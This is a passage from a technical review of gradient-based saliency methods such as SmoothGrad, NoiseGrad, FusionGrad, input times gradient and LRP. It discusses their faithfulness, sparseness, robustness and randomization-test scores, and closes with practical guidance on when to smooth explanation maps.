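The least-squares fit also determines how much worse the plain gradient does:

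$$\mathrm{INFD}(\nabla S_c, x) = \mathrm{INFD}(M^*, x) + \sigma^2\left\|\nabla S_c(x) - \nabla\tilde{S}_c(x)\right\|^2$$

The last term is $\sigma^2$ times the squared distance that Mehrpanah and colleagues add up in the explanation gap. The squared distance therefore measures the error of the smoothed map if we take the plain gradient as the truth, and the excess error of the plain gradient if we want to predict the effect of changes of size $\sigma$. In the ripple example with steps and noise of 0.01, the typical prediction error is 0.031 for the plain slope and 0.007 for the smoothed one.

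Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reach a similar conclusion for eight explanation methods. They show that the methods all fit a linear model to the original model around the input, but differ in which neighbouring inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit. They also prove that no explanation can be best everywhere. For any linear model fitted in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best single linear model for all inputs.

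In removal tests by Han and colleagues, the ranking of the explanation methods depended on how the researchers altered the data. They trained a small network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method ranks features well, this should change the prediction little. When they set the features to zero, Integrated Gradients, input times gradient and LIME were among the best methods. When they instead added normally distributed noise to the same number of features, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best. The network and the explanations were the same in both tests.

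*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes precise another weakness of the plain gradient. It defines an explanation as informative if the explanation rules out some behaviour that the prediction alone would allow. For a linear model, the gradient is informative because it fixes the slope everywhere. But if the model can also have wiggles that change the score by at most a tiny amount, the gradient at one input reveals nothing about the predictions at any finite set of other inputs, because a wiggle can give the gradient any value. The gradient becomes informative again if there is a limit on how fast it can change.

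Günther and colleagues list SmoothGrad as a variant of the gradient and note that many of their negative results carry over to explanations derived from the raw gradient. This result does not carry over to the exact SmoothGrad average, because it averages gradients over a whole neighbourhood. If the wiggles never exceed $\epsilon$, the raw gradient can still be arbitrarily far from the slope of the underlying line, but Stein's lemma keeps each smoothed derivative within $0.8\,\epsilon/\sigma$ of it. With wiggles of $\epsilon = 0.01$ and noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed derivative is within 0.08 of the line's slope.

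Whether SmoothGrad is more faithful than the plain gradient depends on the size of the change being studied. Finding a tiny change that alters the prediction requires the plain gradient, because the smoothed one can miss the sharp response that makes such a change possible. A smoothed map is better for predicting what would happen if a region became visibly darker, provided that its noise is about as large as that change.

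To check this on a real network, one can measure the infidelity of both maps for random changes of, say, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the input range. At SmoothGrad's own noise level, SmoothGrad will have the lower infidelity, apart from sampling error, because it minimises infidelity there by construction. The other sizes show how far that advantage extends. A removal test with natural-looking replacements, such as ROAD, shows whether the advantage holds when whole groups of pixels are removed.

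## Comparing the methods on all properties at once

A full comparison also needs tests of complexity and of dependence on the trained model. Bommer and colleagues tested both, along with robustness and faithfulness, on networks that take temperature maps as input. Their study is the main evidence that smoothed gradients match other methods on robustness but do worse on faithfulness and complexity.

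### Two measures of spread

The study measures complexity with entropy and with the Gini index. Both use the absolute values of the map. Entropy starts from each feature's share of the total importance:

$$p_i = \frac{|M_i|}{\sum_j |M_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is zero if one feature has all the importance and reaches its maximum, $\ln d$, if all $d$ features have equal shares. For the Gini index, sort the absolute values from smallest to largest, $m_1 \le \dots \le m_d$, and compute

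$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (2i-d-1)\,m_i}{d\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i}$$

The Gini index is 0 when all features have equal shares and $1-1/d$ when only one feature is important. A sparse map therefore has low entropy and a high Gini index.

Here are both scores for four pixels in a row. The last column adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, as a rough measure of grain:

| Pixel values | Entropy | Gini index | Jumps between neighbours |
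|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 8, 0, 2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 12 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing tends to turn a map like 8, 0, 2, 0 into one like 4, 3, 2, 1. The entropy more than doubles because more pixels share the importance, but the total of the jumps between neighbouring pixels falls from 12 to 3. The map is therefore more complex in Bommer and colleagues' sense, but less complex in the sense of Mehrpanah and colleagues, who mean fine spatial grain. The two senses are independent. Reordering 4, 3, 2, 1 as 4, 1, 3, 2 doubles the total of the jumps without changing the entropy or the Gini index, since neither depends on where the pixels are.

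### Scrambling the weights or changing the class

The model-parameter randomization test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), scrambles the network's weights. It scrambles the layers either cumulatively or one at a time with the rest left intact. In a linear function the weights are the gradient, so any change to them appears directly in the map. Bommer and colleagues start at the output layer, work back towards the input, and average the correlation between the original map and the new ones, counting a low correlation as good.

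The random-class test leaves the network unchanged and compares the map for the predicted class with the map for another class. It works best when the classes are clearly different. Neighbouring decades share most of their warming pattern, so a correct map for the 2050s should look much like one for the 2060s. Bommer and colleagues therefore recommend the test for data whose classes differ more clearly.

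Contribution methods are at a disadvantage in the weight test because the same input is a factor in both maps. If the inputs, the old derivatives and the new derivatives are all independent and normally distributed, the absolute values of the two gradient maps have a correlation of zero, but those of the two input-times-gradient maps have a correlation of 0.39. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stays visible in the input-times-gradient map however much of the network is random, and Integrated Gradients behaves similarly. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps change a lot, though SmoothGrad's ends up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

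Keeping the signs removes this disadvantage in the example, because if the derivatives have unrelated signs, so do the products. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which Integrated Gradients passed the test only when the testers kept the signs.

Binder and colleagues also have a more serious objection, which is that the test rewards noise. They found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients when the tester blurred out parts of the image. Guided Backpropagation nevertheless did worse than those three when the tester scrambled the weights. To explain the gap, they examined structural similarity, the usual score for comparing the maps. It contains the factor

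$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. They prove that if the covariance cannot be negative, the expected similarity is lowest when it is zero. Two maps of unrelated random specks meet that condition, so a method that ignored the network and returned fresh specks each time would get an almost perfect result. The plain gradient benefits because its maps resemble noise. Binder and colleagues expect SmoothGrad to benefit less.

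Their argument has a further consequence for methods that average over random noise. If the tester draws new noise for each map, sampling error multiplies the correlation between the original and scrambled maps by $1-v$, where $v$ is the share of a map's variance that comes from this error. With $v = 0.3$, a true correlation of 0.5 is measured as 0.35, so the method seems more dependent on the model than it is. As with robustness scores, the tester should also report how well two maps of the intact network agree.

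A faithful map may also stay similar after randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, changing the layers above them can't make the lake affect the output. Binder and colleagues randomized some of the layers in a ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes remained substantially correlated with the original scores, because the shortcut connections carry signals around the randomized layers. A method whose maps don't change at all still has a serious fault. But a lower correlation does not make one method better than another, and the randomization test deserves less weight than the other tests when comparing methods.

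### Temperature maps and a random yardstick

Bommer and colleagues took their data from a climate model that simulated the years 1920 to 2080 forty times, with slightly different starting conditions. Each simulated year gives one temperature map of 144 by 95 grid cells, or 13,680 features. They standardized every cell, so that 0 is its average temperature and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The network classifies each map by decade.

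The researchers trained a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to all units of the next layer, and a convolutional network (CNN) with one convolutional layer. On test data, the MLP predicted the correct decade 65% of the time and the CNN 70%. The researchers then explained only correct predictions and averaged each score over 50 explanations.

Raw scores on different tests have different scales, so they converted each one into a skill score, an idea from weather forecasting. If $q$ is a method's score and $q_r$ the score of a random map, the skill is

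$$1 - \frac{q}{q_r} \;\;\text{if a perfect score is 0}, \qquad \frac{q - q_r}{1 - q_r} \;\;\text{if a perfect score is 1}$$

The random map has values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A skill of 0 means the method does no better than this map, and 1 means a perfect score.

The same skill can mean very different things on different tests. A map that spreads all its importance evenly over a tenth of the cells has a Gini index of 0.9, compared with about 0.33 for the random map, so its skill is 0.85. Its entropy is 7.22, compared with 9.33 for the random map, so by entropy its skill is only 0.23. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of cells, so even a large difference in spread changes it little. Bommer and colleagues likewise found the Gini index more informative for their data, although they attribute this to the natural variability of the climate.

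On the MLP, every method had a robustness skill between 0.85 and 0.93. Contribution methods led on sparseness and on faithfulness, with a faithfulness skill of up to 0.6. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad led on the weight-scrambling test.

The published figures show the individual scores only as bars, but an earlier version of the paper lists the ranks. In each cell below, the first number is for the MLP and the second for the CNN. A rank of 1 is best, and methods whose scores differ by less than the standard error share a rank:

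| Method | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Robustness | Weight test | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| NoiseGrad | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 5 |
| FusionGrad | 5 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 5 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Input times gradient | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 |
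| LRP, z-rule | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 5 / 7 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 3 |

The z-rule of LRP passes on both positive and negative contributions. Bommer and colleagues note that it is theoretically equivalent to input times gradient, and the two have identical ranks throughout. The lead of the contribution methods therefore rests on fewer independent results than there are rows.

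### Why contribution methods win on faithfulness

The plain gradient shares the losses of the three noise methods, so noise cannot be the main cause. The cause is that removal tests measure contributions, and a gradient measures sensitivity. Take the score

$$y = 2x_1 + x_2$$

at $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and remove a feature by setting it to zero:

| Feature | Fall in the score when removed | Gradient | Input times gradient |
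|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0.1$ | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| $x_2 = 3$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $x_2 = -3$ instead | −3 | 1 | −3 |

The gradient ranks $x_1$ first, although removing $x_2$ changes the score fifteen times as much. In the last row, it also gets the direction of $x_2$'s effect wrong. Removing $x_2$ when it is −3 raises the score by 3, but its derivative of 1 suggests that it supports the score. Smoothing doesn't change this, because the average gradient of this linear function is $(2, 1)$ whatever the noise.

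Negative inputs are common in the climate data, where about half the values lie below zero by construction. A simple calculation shows how much that can cost. Let $t$ be the distance from a feature's masking value to its actual value, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ over the features. In a linear model whose derivatives average zero and are unrelated to the inputs, the correlation between the gradient and the effect of removal is

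$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + s^2}}$$

If a photograph's pixel values are spread evenly between black and white and the tester masks pixels with black, then $\mu = 0.5$ and $s = 0.29$, so the gradient scores 0.87. If the inputs are standardized temperatures masked with their average, then $\mu = 0$ and the gradient scores zero. The same kind of explanation of the same kind of model can therefore look excellent or worthless on this test, depending on the data and how they are masked.

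Bommer and colleagues masked cells with random values between 0 and 1 instead of the average, because these values look most like noise in standardized weather data. They warn that faithfulness scores depend strongly on this choice. On average, a masked cell becomes half a standard deviation warmer than usual. In the linear model, this would give the gradient a score of −0.43. Input times gradient would score 0.87 instead of a perfect 1, because it multiplies by the distance from zero rather than from the masking value. Scores for a trained network differ from these, because many cells are warm at once in the later decades and the network has learned to respond to that.

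The results for LRP's αβ-rule support the point about signs. It is a contribution method, but the version in the study follows only positive contributions. Accounting for the size of each input doesn't help much if the explanation leaves out the evidence against the class, and this version ranked joint last for faithfulness on the MLP and last on the CNN.

Noise has a small effect of its own. In the earlier version, the plain gradient is the most faithful on both networks, followed by SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and then FusionGrad. The more cautious conclusion in the revised text is that averaging over noisy inputs does not consistently improve faithfulness and sometimes lowers it. Ranks don't show the size of these losses, which could be tiny. The correlation for each explanation is computed from 50 random sets of 40 cells, so its typical error is around 0.14 when the true correlation is low.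 Averaging over 50 explanations reduces that to about 0.02, so methods a few hundredths apart can have different ranks.

The study does not include a smoothed map multiplied by the input. Adding SmoothGrad times input would complete a comparison of four methods, with and without noise and with and without multiplying by the input, making it possible to measure each effect separately. If the explanation above is right, SmoothGrad times input should score close to input times gradient.

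### Why their maps are sparser

Multiplying by the input also makes a map sparser, and it would do so even if the gradient were meaningless. Multiply a map of pure normal noise, whose Gini index is about 0.41, by an unrelated, normally distributed input, and the index becomes

$$\frac{\pi}{2} - 1 \approx 0.57$$

because a product is large only where both factors are large, and close to zero where either is. The skill score rises from 0.12 to 0.36 without the map telling a user anything new about the network. Standardized temperatures have many values near zero, so input times gradient gets some of this advantage automatically. Only sparseness beyond that amount could reflect what the network has learned.

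Averaging tends to make maps less sparse because it removes isolated extreme values. In the earlier version of the study, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and FusionGrad produced the three least sparse sets of maps on the MLP. NoiseGrad's maps were sparser than the plain gradient's, so averaging doesn't always spread importance more widely. However, each NoiseGrad map used 20 noisy networks, and some of the sparseness may come from sampling error that more networks would remove.

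### Why nearly every method looked robust

Small differences between the robustness scores on the MLP correspond to large differences in stability. A skill of 0.85 means that a map changes 15% as much as the random reference does, and a skill of 0.93 means 7%, so one method could be about twice as stable as another with a score only 0.08 higher.

The reference is easy to beat. Bommer and colleagues drew a new random map every time the test altered the input, so the reference changes as much as two unrelated random maps differ. They had little choice, because a fixed random map would be perfectly robust and the formula would divide by zero. But the test altered the input by only 0.1, a tenth of a cell's natural variation, and almost any calculation that depends smoothly on the input then changes far less than a newly drawn random map. A stricter reference would be the typical difference between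 one method's maps for two unrelated years.

A large benefit from smoothing would have been visible even on this scale. In the digit benchmark of Bykov and colleagues, FusionGrad's sensitivity was a fifth of the plain gradient's. The same reduction would raise a skill score from 0.85 to 0.97, above every score on the MLP. Bommer and colleagues found that neither SmoothGrad nor NoiseGrad significantly improved on the plain gradient for the MLP. They attribute this to the variability of the climate data, which makes it hard to choose a useful amount of noise.

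The networks' depth may be another reason. Gradients fluctuate more from one input to the next as a network gets deeper, and the CNN has only one convolutional layer, followed by pooling and fully connected layers, so there may have been little fluctuation to average out. If so, the study provides little evidence about the deep image classifiers for which Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad.

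The noise settings are also a problem. For SmoothGrad, Bommer and colleagues used noise of 25% of the range, more than the usual 10% to 20%, and they took the range from the whole dataset instead of the single map. If standardized temperatures ran from −4 to 4, the noise would have a standard deviation of 2, twice a cell's natural variation. They gave FusionGrad the same input noise and half of NoiseGrad's weight noise, although Bykov and colleagues recommend halving both. This mismatch seems to be left over from the earlier version, in which SmoothGrad's noise was 50% of the range and FusionGrad's was half that. Bommer and colleagues later lowered the noise for SmoothGrad but not for FusionGrad. They acknowledged in the earlier version that perturbed maps may end up in another decade, in which case the average loses evidence for the right one.

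On the CNN, the revised study reports that SmoothGrad and FusionGrad increased robustness, while NoiseGrad reduced it. Sampling error could explain NoiseGrad's loss. In a linear model, averaging 20 networks with weight noise of 0.25 leaves a typical error of 5.6% in each derivative. Two NoiseGrad maps of the same input then differ by about 8% of their length, while the plain gradient of a linear model never changes. SmoothGrad averaged 150 gradients and FusionGrad 400, which gave them an advantage over NoiseGrad regardless of where the noise was added.

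FusionGrad's gain is harder to trust, because in the earlier version of the paper it had the lowest robustness rank on the same type of network with the same noise settings. Something else must have changed between the versions, whether in the trained networks, the sampled maps or the test. The journal version, which Bommer and colleagues published in 2024, is the better one to rely on, but this reversal suggests that small differences between the noise methods would not reappear if the experiment were repeated.

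FusionGrad also ranked first for localization on the CNN. The test checks whether the highest-ranked cells fall in a part of the North Atlantic that cools while most of the world warms, a known feature of climate change. A high score is good evidence for a method only if the network relies on that patch, which is not certain. Bommer and colleagues consider localization more useful for checking what a network has learned than for ranking explanation methods, because most of the scores were high and overlapped.

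They chose the z-rule of LRP for the MLP, and suggested adding a sensitivity method such as SmoothGrad to show other aspects of the decision. The choice is reasonable because they wanted to know how much the North Atlantic contributed to a particular prediction. They would need a sensitivity method to find out how the prediction would respond to slightly warmer water there.

### Photographs give a different picture

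Comparisons on photographs and deeper networks do not reproduce the whole pattern. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests explanations of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 565 ImageNet photographs in which people have marked the exact outline of each object. The researchers tuned the settings of every adjustable method on separate images, and for SmoothGrad they arrived at 50 copies with noise of 20% of the range. These are some of the results, including those for LRP-γ, a version of LRP that gives positive contributions extra weight:

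| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | LRP-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization (higher is better) | 0.411 | 0.517 | 0.644 |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | 8.08 | 7.02 | 6.64 |
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 1.290 | 0.597 | 0.300 |
| Seconds per image | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.08 |

On this network, SmoothGrad improved on the plain gradient in every respect except speed. On pixel flipping, a removal test of faithfulness, it closed about three quarters of the gap between the plain gradient and LRP-γ. It also more than halved the sensitivity, but LRP-γ was still twice as stable as SmoothGrad and took a fourteenth of the time.

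The main results leave out input times gradient, so we can't tell how much of LRP-γ's lead comes from measuring contributions. LRP also changes how signals travel back through the network, which can suppress fluctuations without any averaging. The paper also finds the familiar trade-off with randomization. After the researchers scrambled the transformer's weights, the map from LRP's αβ-rule stayed closer to its original than any other method's, with a rank correlation of 0.454.

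*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reports an even larger gain from smoothing. Its insertion test, like the one Myana and colleagues ran, reveals pixels in order of rank and gives higher scores when the classifier's confidence rises faster. On a ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored 0.467 and SmoothGrad 0.626. A random map scored 0.352, and a map that ranks the centre of every image highest scored 0.577. The plain gradient therefore did worse than a map that ignores both the photograph and the network. SmoothGrad beat the centre map by only 0.05 and scored well below RISE, which reached 0.735.

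The centre map's result is also a reason for caution about the test. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, and a classifier recognises an object sooner when its pixels are together than when they are scattered. A smoother map reveals more connected patches, so part of SmoothGrad's gain may come from the shape of those patches rather than a better ranking of what the network uses.

Contrary to the climate result, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad frequently score higher on faithfulness than input times gradient and Integrated Gradients in the studies it compares. The latter two often score low. The survey also reports that popular tests, including ROAD, give inconsistent results across models, datasets and even stages of training.

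Two separate effects could reconcile these results. Multiplying by the input helps in a removal test, especially when features lie on both sides of their masking value, as the temperatures do. Smoothing helps when the gradient fluctuates a lot over input changes much smaller than those in the test, as it often does in deep image classifiers. In the climate study, the data favoured multiplication, and the networks were shallow, so smoothing could help little. With a deep network and photographs masked in black, multiplication helps less and smoothing helps more, so a smoothed sensitivity can outperform an unsmoothed contribution.

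The choice of test can also favour one family of methods more subtly. *NObSP* (2026), which proposes another explanation method, argues that no single metric is neutral across families. It tests coarse maps, which mark whole regions, by deleting regions, because deleting single pixels does not match the maps' scale. A gradient map has a value for every pixel, but smoothing gives it broader structure. A tester who compares a smoothed gradient map with both fine and coarse maps should therefore run the removal test with single pixels and with patches, and report both rankings.

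## How to decide whether to smooth

The best map depends on what its user wants to know, so a benchmark ranking is a poor place to start. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Does the user want to know how the score would respond to a change (sensitivity), or how much each feature added to it (contribution)?
2. How large a change in the input matters?
3. What can the user access, and how much computation can each map take?
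4. Which property must not fail?

The order matters because later choices can't repair an early mistake. No amount of noise turns a sensitivity into a contribution, for example.

### Sensitivity or contribution

A gradient map provides sensitivities with or without smoothing. The simplest way to get contributions from SmoothGrad is to multiply each smoothed derivative by the feature's distance from a baseline value $x'_i$:

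$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\hat{M}_{c,i}(x)$$

With a baseline of zero, this is SmoothGrad times input. Like input times gradient, it hides any feature whose value is zero. Sarpong and Commey advise against a zero baseline for images and suggest a blurred or average image instead. But a blurred baseline hides areas that blurring leaves unchanged, such as a clear sky.

The product also assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and has almost levelled off by then. The slope at $x = 1$ is 0.034, so gradient times input credits the feature with only 0.034. Smoothing with noise of 0.2 increases this to 0.056. Integrated Gradients recovers the full 0.993 because it averages the slope from 0 to 1. When scores level off, Integrated Gradients is a better starting point than a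 smoothed gradient times the input, and the user can still average it over noisy copies of the input.

### The size of the change

The plain gradient suits changes too small to see. A smoothed map usually suits visible changes to individual pixel values, with noise about as large as the change.

Many questions, however, are about regions. If every pixel in a patch brightens by the same small amount, the score changes by that amount times the sum of the patch's signed derivatives. Summing or averaging neighbouring values in the finished map therefore shows how the score responds to a patch. SmoothGrad does not do this by itself.

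*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares SmoothGrad with averaging the finished map over a small window, for both Integrated Gradients and input times gradient. Window averaging located objects significantly better, except for input times gradient on a ResNet-18. It also took much less computation. The researchers used SmoothGrad's best noise level between 1% and 30%, but averaged only 15 noisy copies, which leaves considerable sampling error. Still, window averaging is a sensible first thing to try for anyone who mainly wants a more readable map.

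The most direct way to find out how a network's output would change without a whole object is to remove the object from the input and run the network again. A map can suggest which object to remove.

### Access and cost

SmoothGrad requires gradients with respect to the input, and NoiseGrad and FusionGrad also require permission to overwrite the weights. If a service returns only scores, C-LIME, the linear fit that Agarwal and colleagues studied, can replace SmoothGrad for small tables but not for photographs.

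The extra computing time for smoothing hardly matters for a single image. For 100,000 photographs, at the speeds in the vision-transformer comparison, SmoothGrad would take 31 hours and the plain gradient about half an hour, so a faster method becomes attractive.

You can calculate part of the average instead of sampling it. If a ReLU unit's input is $z$ and the noise reaching it is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average slope is $\Phi(z/\sigma)$. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* introduces SoftPullback, which uses a soft value of this kind in the backward pass, where an ordinary gradient would use 0 or 1. The forward pass and the predictions stay the same. For $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ at $x = 1.05$ with noise of standard deviation 0.2, the formula gives the exact SmoothGrad slope, $\Phi(0.25) = 0.599$, in one pass.

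In a deep network the shortcut is only approximate, because it treats the units as if they switched on and off independently. For example, applying a second ReLU to the output of the first changes nothing, so the true average slope is still 0.599, but the shortcut multiplies the two soft slopes and gives 0.359.

The approximation nevertheless did well on a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

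| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 83.3 | 0.241 | 0.952 |
| Integrated Gradients | 66.8 | 0.244 | 0.788 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.331 | 0.639 |
| FusionGrad | 58.5 | 0.344 | 0.855 |
| SoftPullback | 6.0 | 0.389 | 0.119 |
| SoftPullback averaged over noisy inputs | 8.1 | 0.326 | 0.220 |

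Infidelity depends on the scale of a map unless the tester corrects for it, so the large drop in infidelity may partly reflect scale. On faithfulness correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, SoftPullback's lead over SmoothGrad is modest. Averaging SoftPullback over noisy inputs made all three scores worse, perhaps because the soft slopes had already removed most of the grain and sampling added new errors. On a transformer, replacing gradients with pullbacks was less reliable, improving 13 of 20 scores and worsening five.

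FusionGrad's maps were less stable than SmoothGrad's in this test, although they were more stable in the test on pasted digits. Since robustness was the main argument for FusionGrad, SmoothGrad is the safer default when the user has no time to tune the weight noise.

Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) present SmoothDiff, another replacement for sampling, in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. SmoothDiff breaks the network's expected derivative into parts and deals only with the non-linear units, where the fluctuations arise. They report that it is more than 100 times as fast as sampling. Because SmoothDiff needs at least one ordinary backward pass, it can be at most about 50 times as fast as SmoothGrad with 50 copies, so the reported speedup presumably refers to SmoothGrad runs with more copies. Users who are satisfied with 50 copies should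 expect a smaller speedup.

Replacing each ReLU with a softplus after training, as Dombrowski and colleagues did, also takes a single pass. Unlike SoftPullback, it always produces a surrogate network, which the user can run on test images to check whether its predictions match the original's. SoftPullback's map need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no surrogate to check.

A sensible way to test any of these shortcuts is to compare it with a long SmoothGrad run, using perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each image, on a few dozen images. If the two rank the pixels almost identically, the shortcut is good enough for the remaining images.

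### Training a smoother network

A team that has not yet settled on a network can train one whose plain gradients are already smooth. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this by training with softplus units instead of ReLU. On Imagenette, this lowered the expected frequency of the plain gradient, their measure of grain, from 0.390 to 0.202, well below what SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network. This approach also leaves no explanation gap, because the map is the gradient of the network it explains.

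However, the softplus network is a different trained model. Softplus networks took longer to train, and Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a preset validation accuracy to keep the comparison fair. Two networks with the same accuracy can rely on different features. The remedy therefore helps if the team deploys the softplus network. If the team keeps using the ReLU network, it may learn little about that network from a map of the softplus one.

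Bhusal and Alam combine two changes to training. The first is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to make it fail. The second is a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each of the network's internal feature maps with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the unblurred maps. These are the results for plain gradient maps:

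| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Sparseness | Relative output stability (lower is better) | ROAD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
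| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Relative output stability measures how much a map changes compared with the network's outputs. Adversarial training made it worse. The smoothing block reversed part of this decline, though networks with a Gaussian filter never quite matched ordinary training. On Imagenette, networks with mean and median filters beat ordinary training, scoring 2.52 and 2.55. When the researchers added noise to the input, the smoothed networks' maps changed least.

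Unlike SmoothGrad, this approach makes maps sparser. But it raised the error rate on Imagenette from 3.7% to 33.4%, which is hard to justify for better maps unless the network needs protection against adversarial attacks anyway. Bhusal and Alam did not compare their maps with SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary network, so their results don't show how much of the gain was available without retraining.

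They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 on a five-point scale. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 with ordinary training, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with the smoothing block. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the map from the smoothed network the most comprehensible.

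Worryingly, participants trusted the smoothed network more after seeing its maps, even though it makes about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one on both datasets. The study measured how convincing the maps were, not whether they helped anyone learn what the network relied on.

### The property that must not fail

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, draw on earlier user studies to match properties to tasks. They recommend prioritising faithfulness over low complexity for auditing a model, robustness over faithfulness for reasoning about what would happen in new cases, and smoothness over faithfulness for detecting bias. Smoothness here means that neighbouring pixels have similar values, which is different from robustness.

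The advice on bias is not settled. The same paper also cites a study in which detecting bias called for a more faithful explanation, even if it was less compact.

Their own method lets the user set the balance. For a fixed list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it searches for the maps $w_1, \dots, w_N$ that minimise

$$\lambda_F\sum_n \|w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\|^2+\lambda_R\sum_{n,m} s_{nm}\|w_n-w_m\|^2+\lambda_S\sum_n\sum_{d,e} t_{de}\,(w_{n,d}-w_{n,e})^2$$

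The first sum penalises distance from the plain gradient. The second penalises differences between the maps of similar inputs, where $s_{nm}$ measures how similar two inputs are. The third penalises differences between the values of similar features within one map, such as neighbouring pixels. The weights $\lambda_F$, $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_S$ set the importance of faithfulness, robustness and smoothness. For inputs that are not known in advance, Tadesse and colleagues treat the gradients as noisy observations of an unknown explanation function and estimate it by Gaussian process regression, a standard way to fit smooth functions.

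One of their tests uses a sum of cubes, for which more SmoothGrad noise did not improve robustness at all and only reduced faithfulness. A single feature shows why. The slope of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, and SmoothGrad returns $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$. It adds the same constant everywhere, so the maps of two inputs remain just as far apart:

| Method | Value at $x=0$ | Value at $x=2$ | Difference | Squared distance from the plain gradients |
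|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | 3 | 15 | 12 | 18 |
| Optimized, $\lambda_R = \lambda_F/4$ | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 |

The last row sets $s_{nm} = 1$ and $\lambda_S = 0$. At the same distance from the plain gradients, optimization halves the difference between the maps.

That is an improvement by the chosen measures, but the measures are open to question. The function responds more strongly at $x = 2$ than at $x = 0$, and the optimized maps understate the difference. SmoothGrad's value of 15 has a clear meaning as the best-fitting slope over the noisy copies, while 9 is a compromise between two inputs. The cube is also already smooth, so SmoothGrad had no grain to remove. The result is a good reason not to assume that more noise always improves robustness, but it is weak evidence about deep image classifiers.

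Tadesse and colleagues also applied the regression version to a ResNet-50, so the approach can handle photographs. But some properties require solving a quadratic program, which they acknowledge becomes slow. Optimized maps are most suitable when a user can state the desired balance in advance and has a limited number of inputs to explain.

For everyone else, the property that must not fail usually points to a simpler choice:

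- *Robustness to small input changes:* SmoothGrad or a deterministic version of it.
- *Faithfulness to tiny changes:* the plain gradient.
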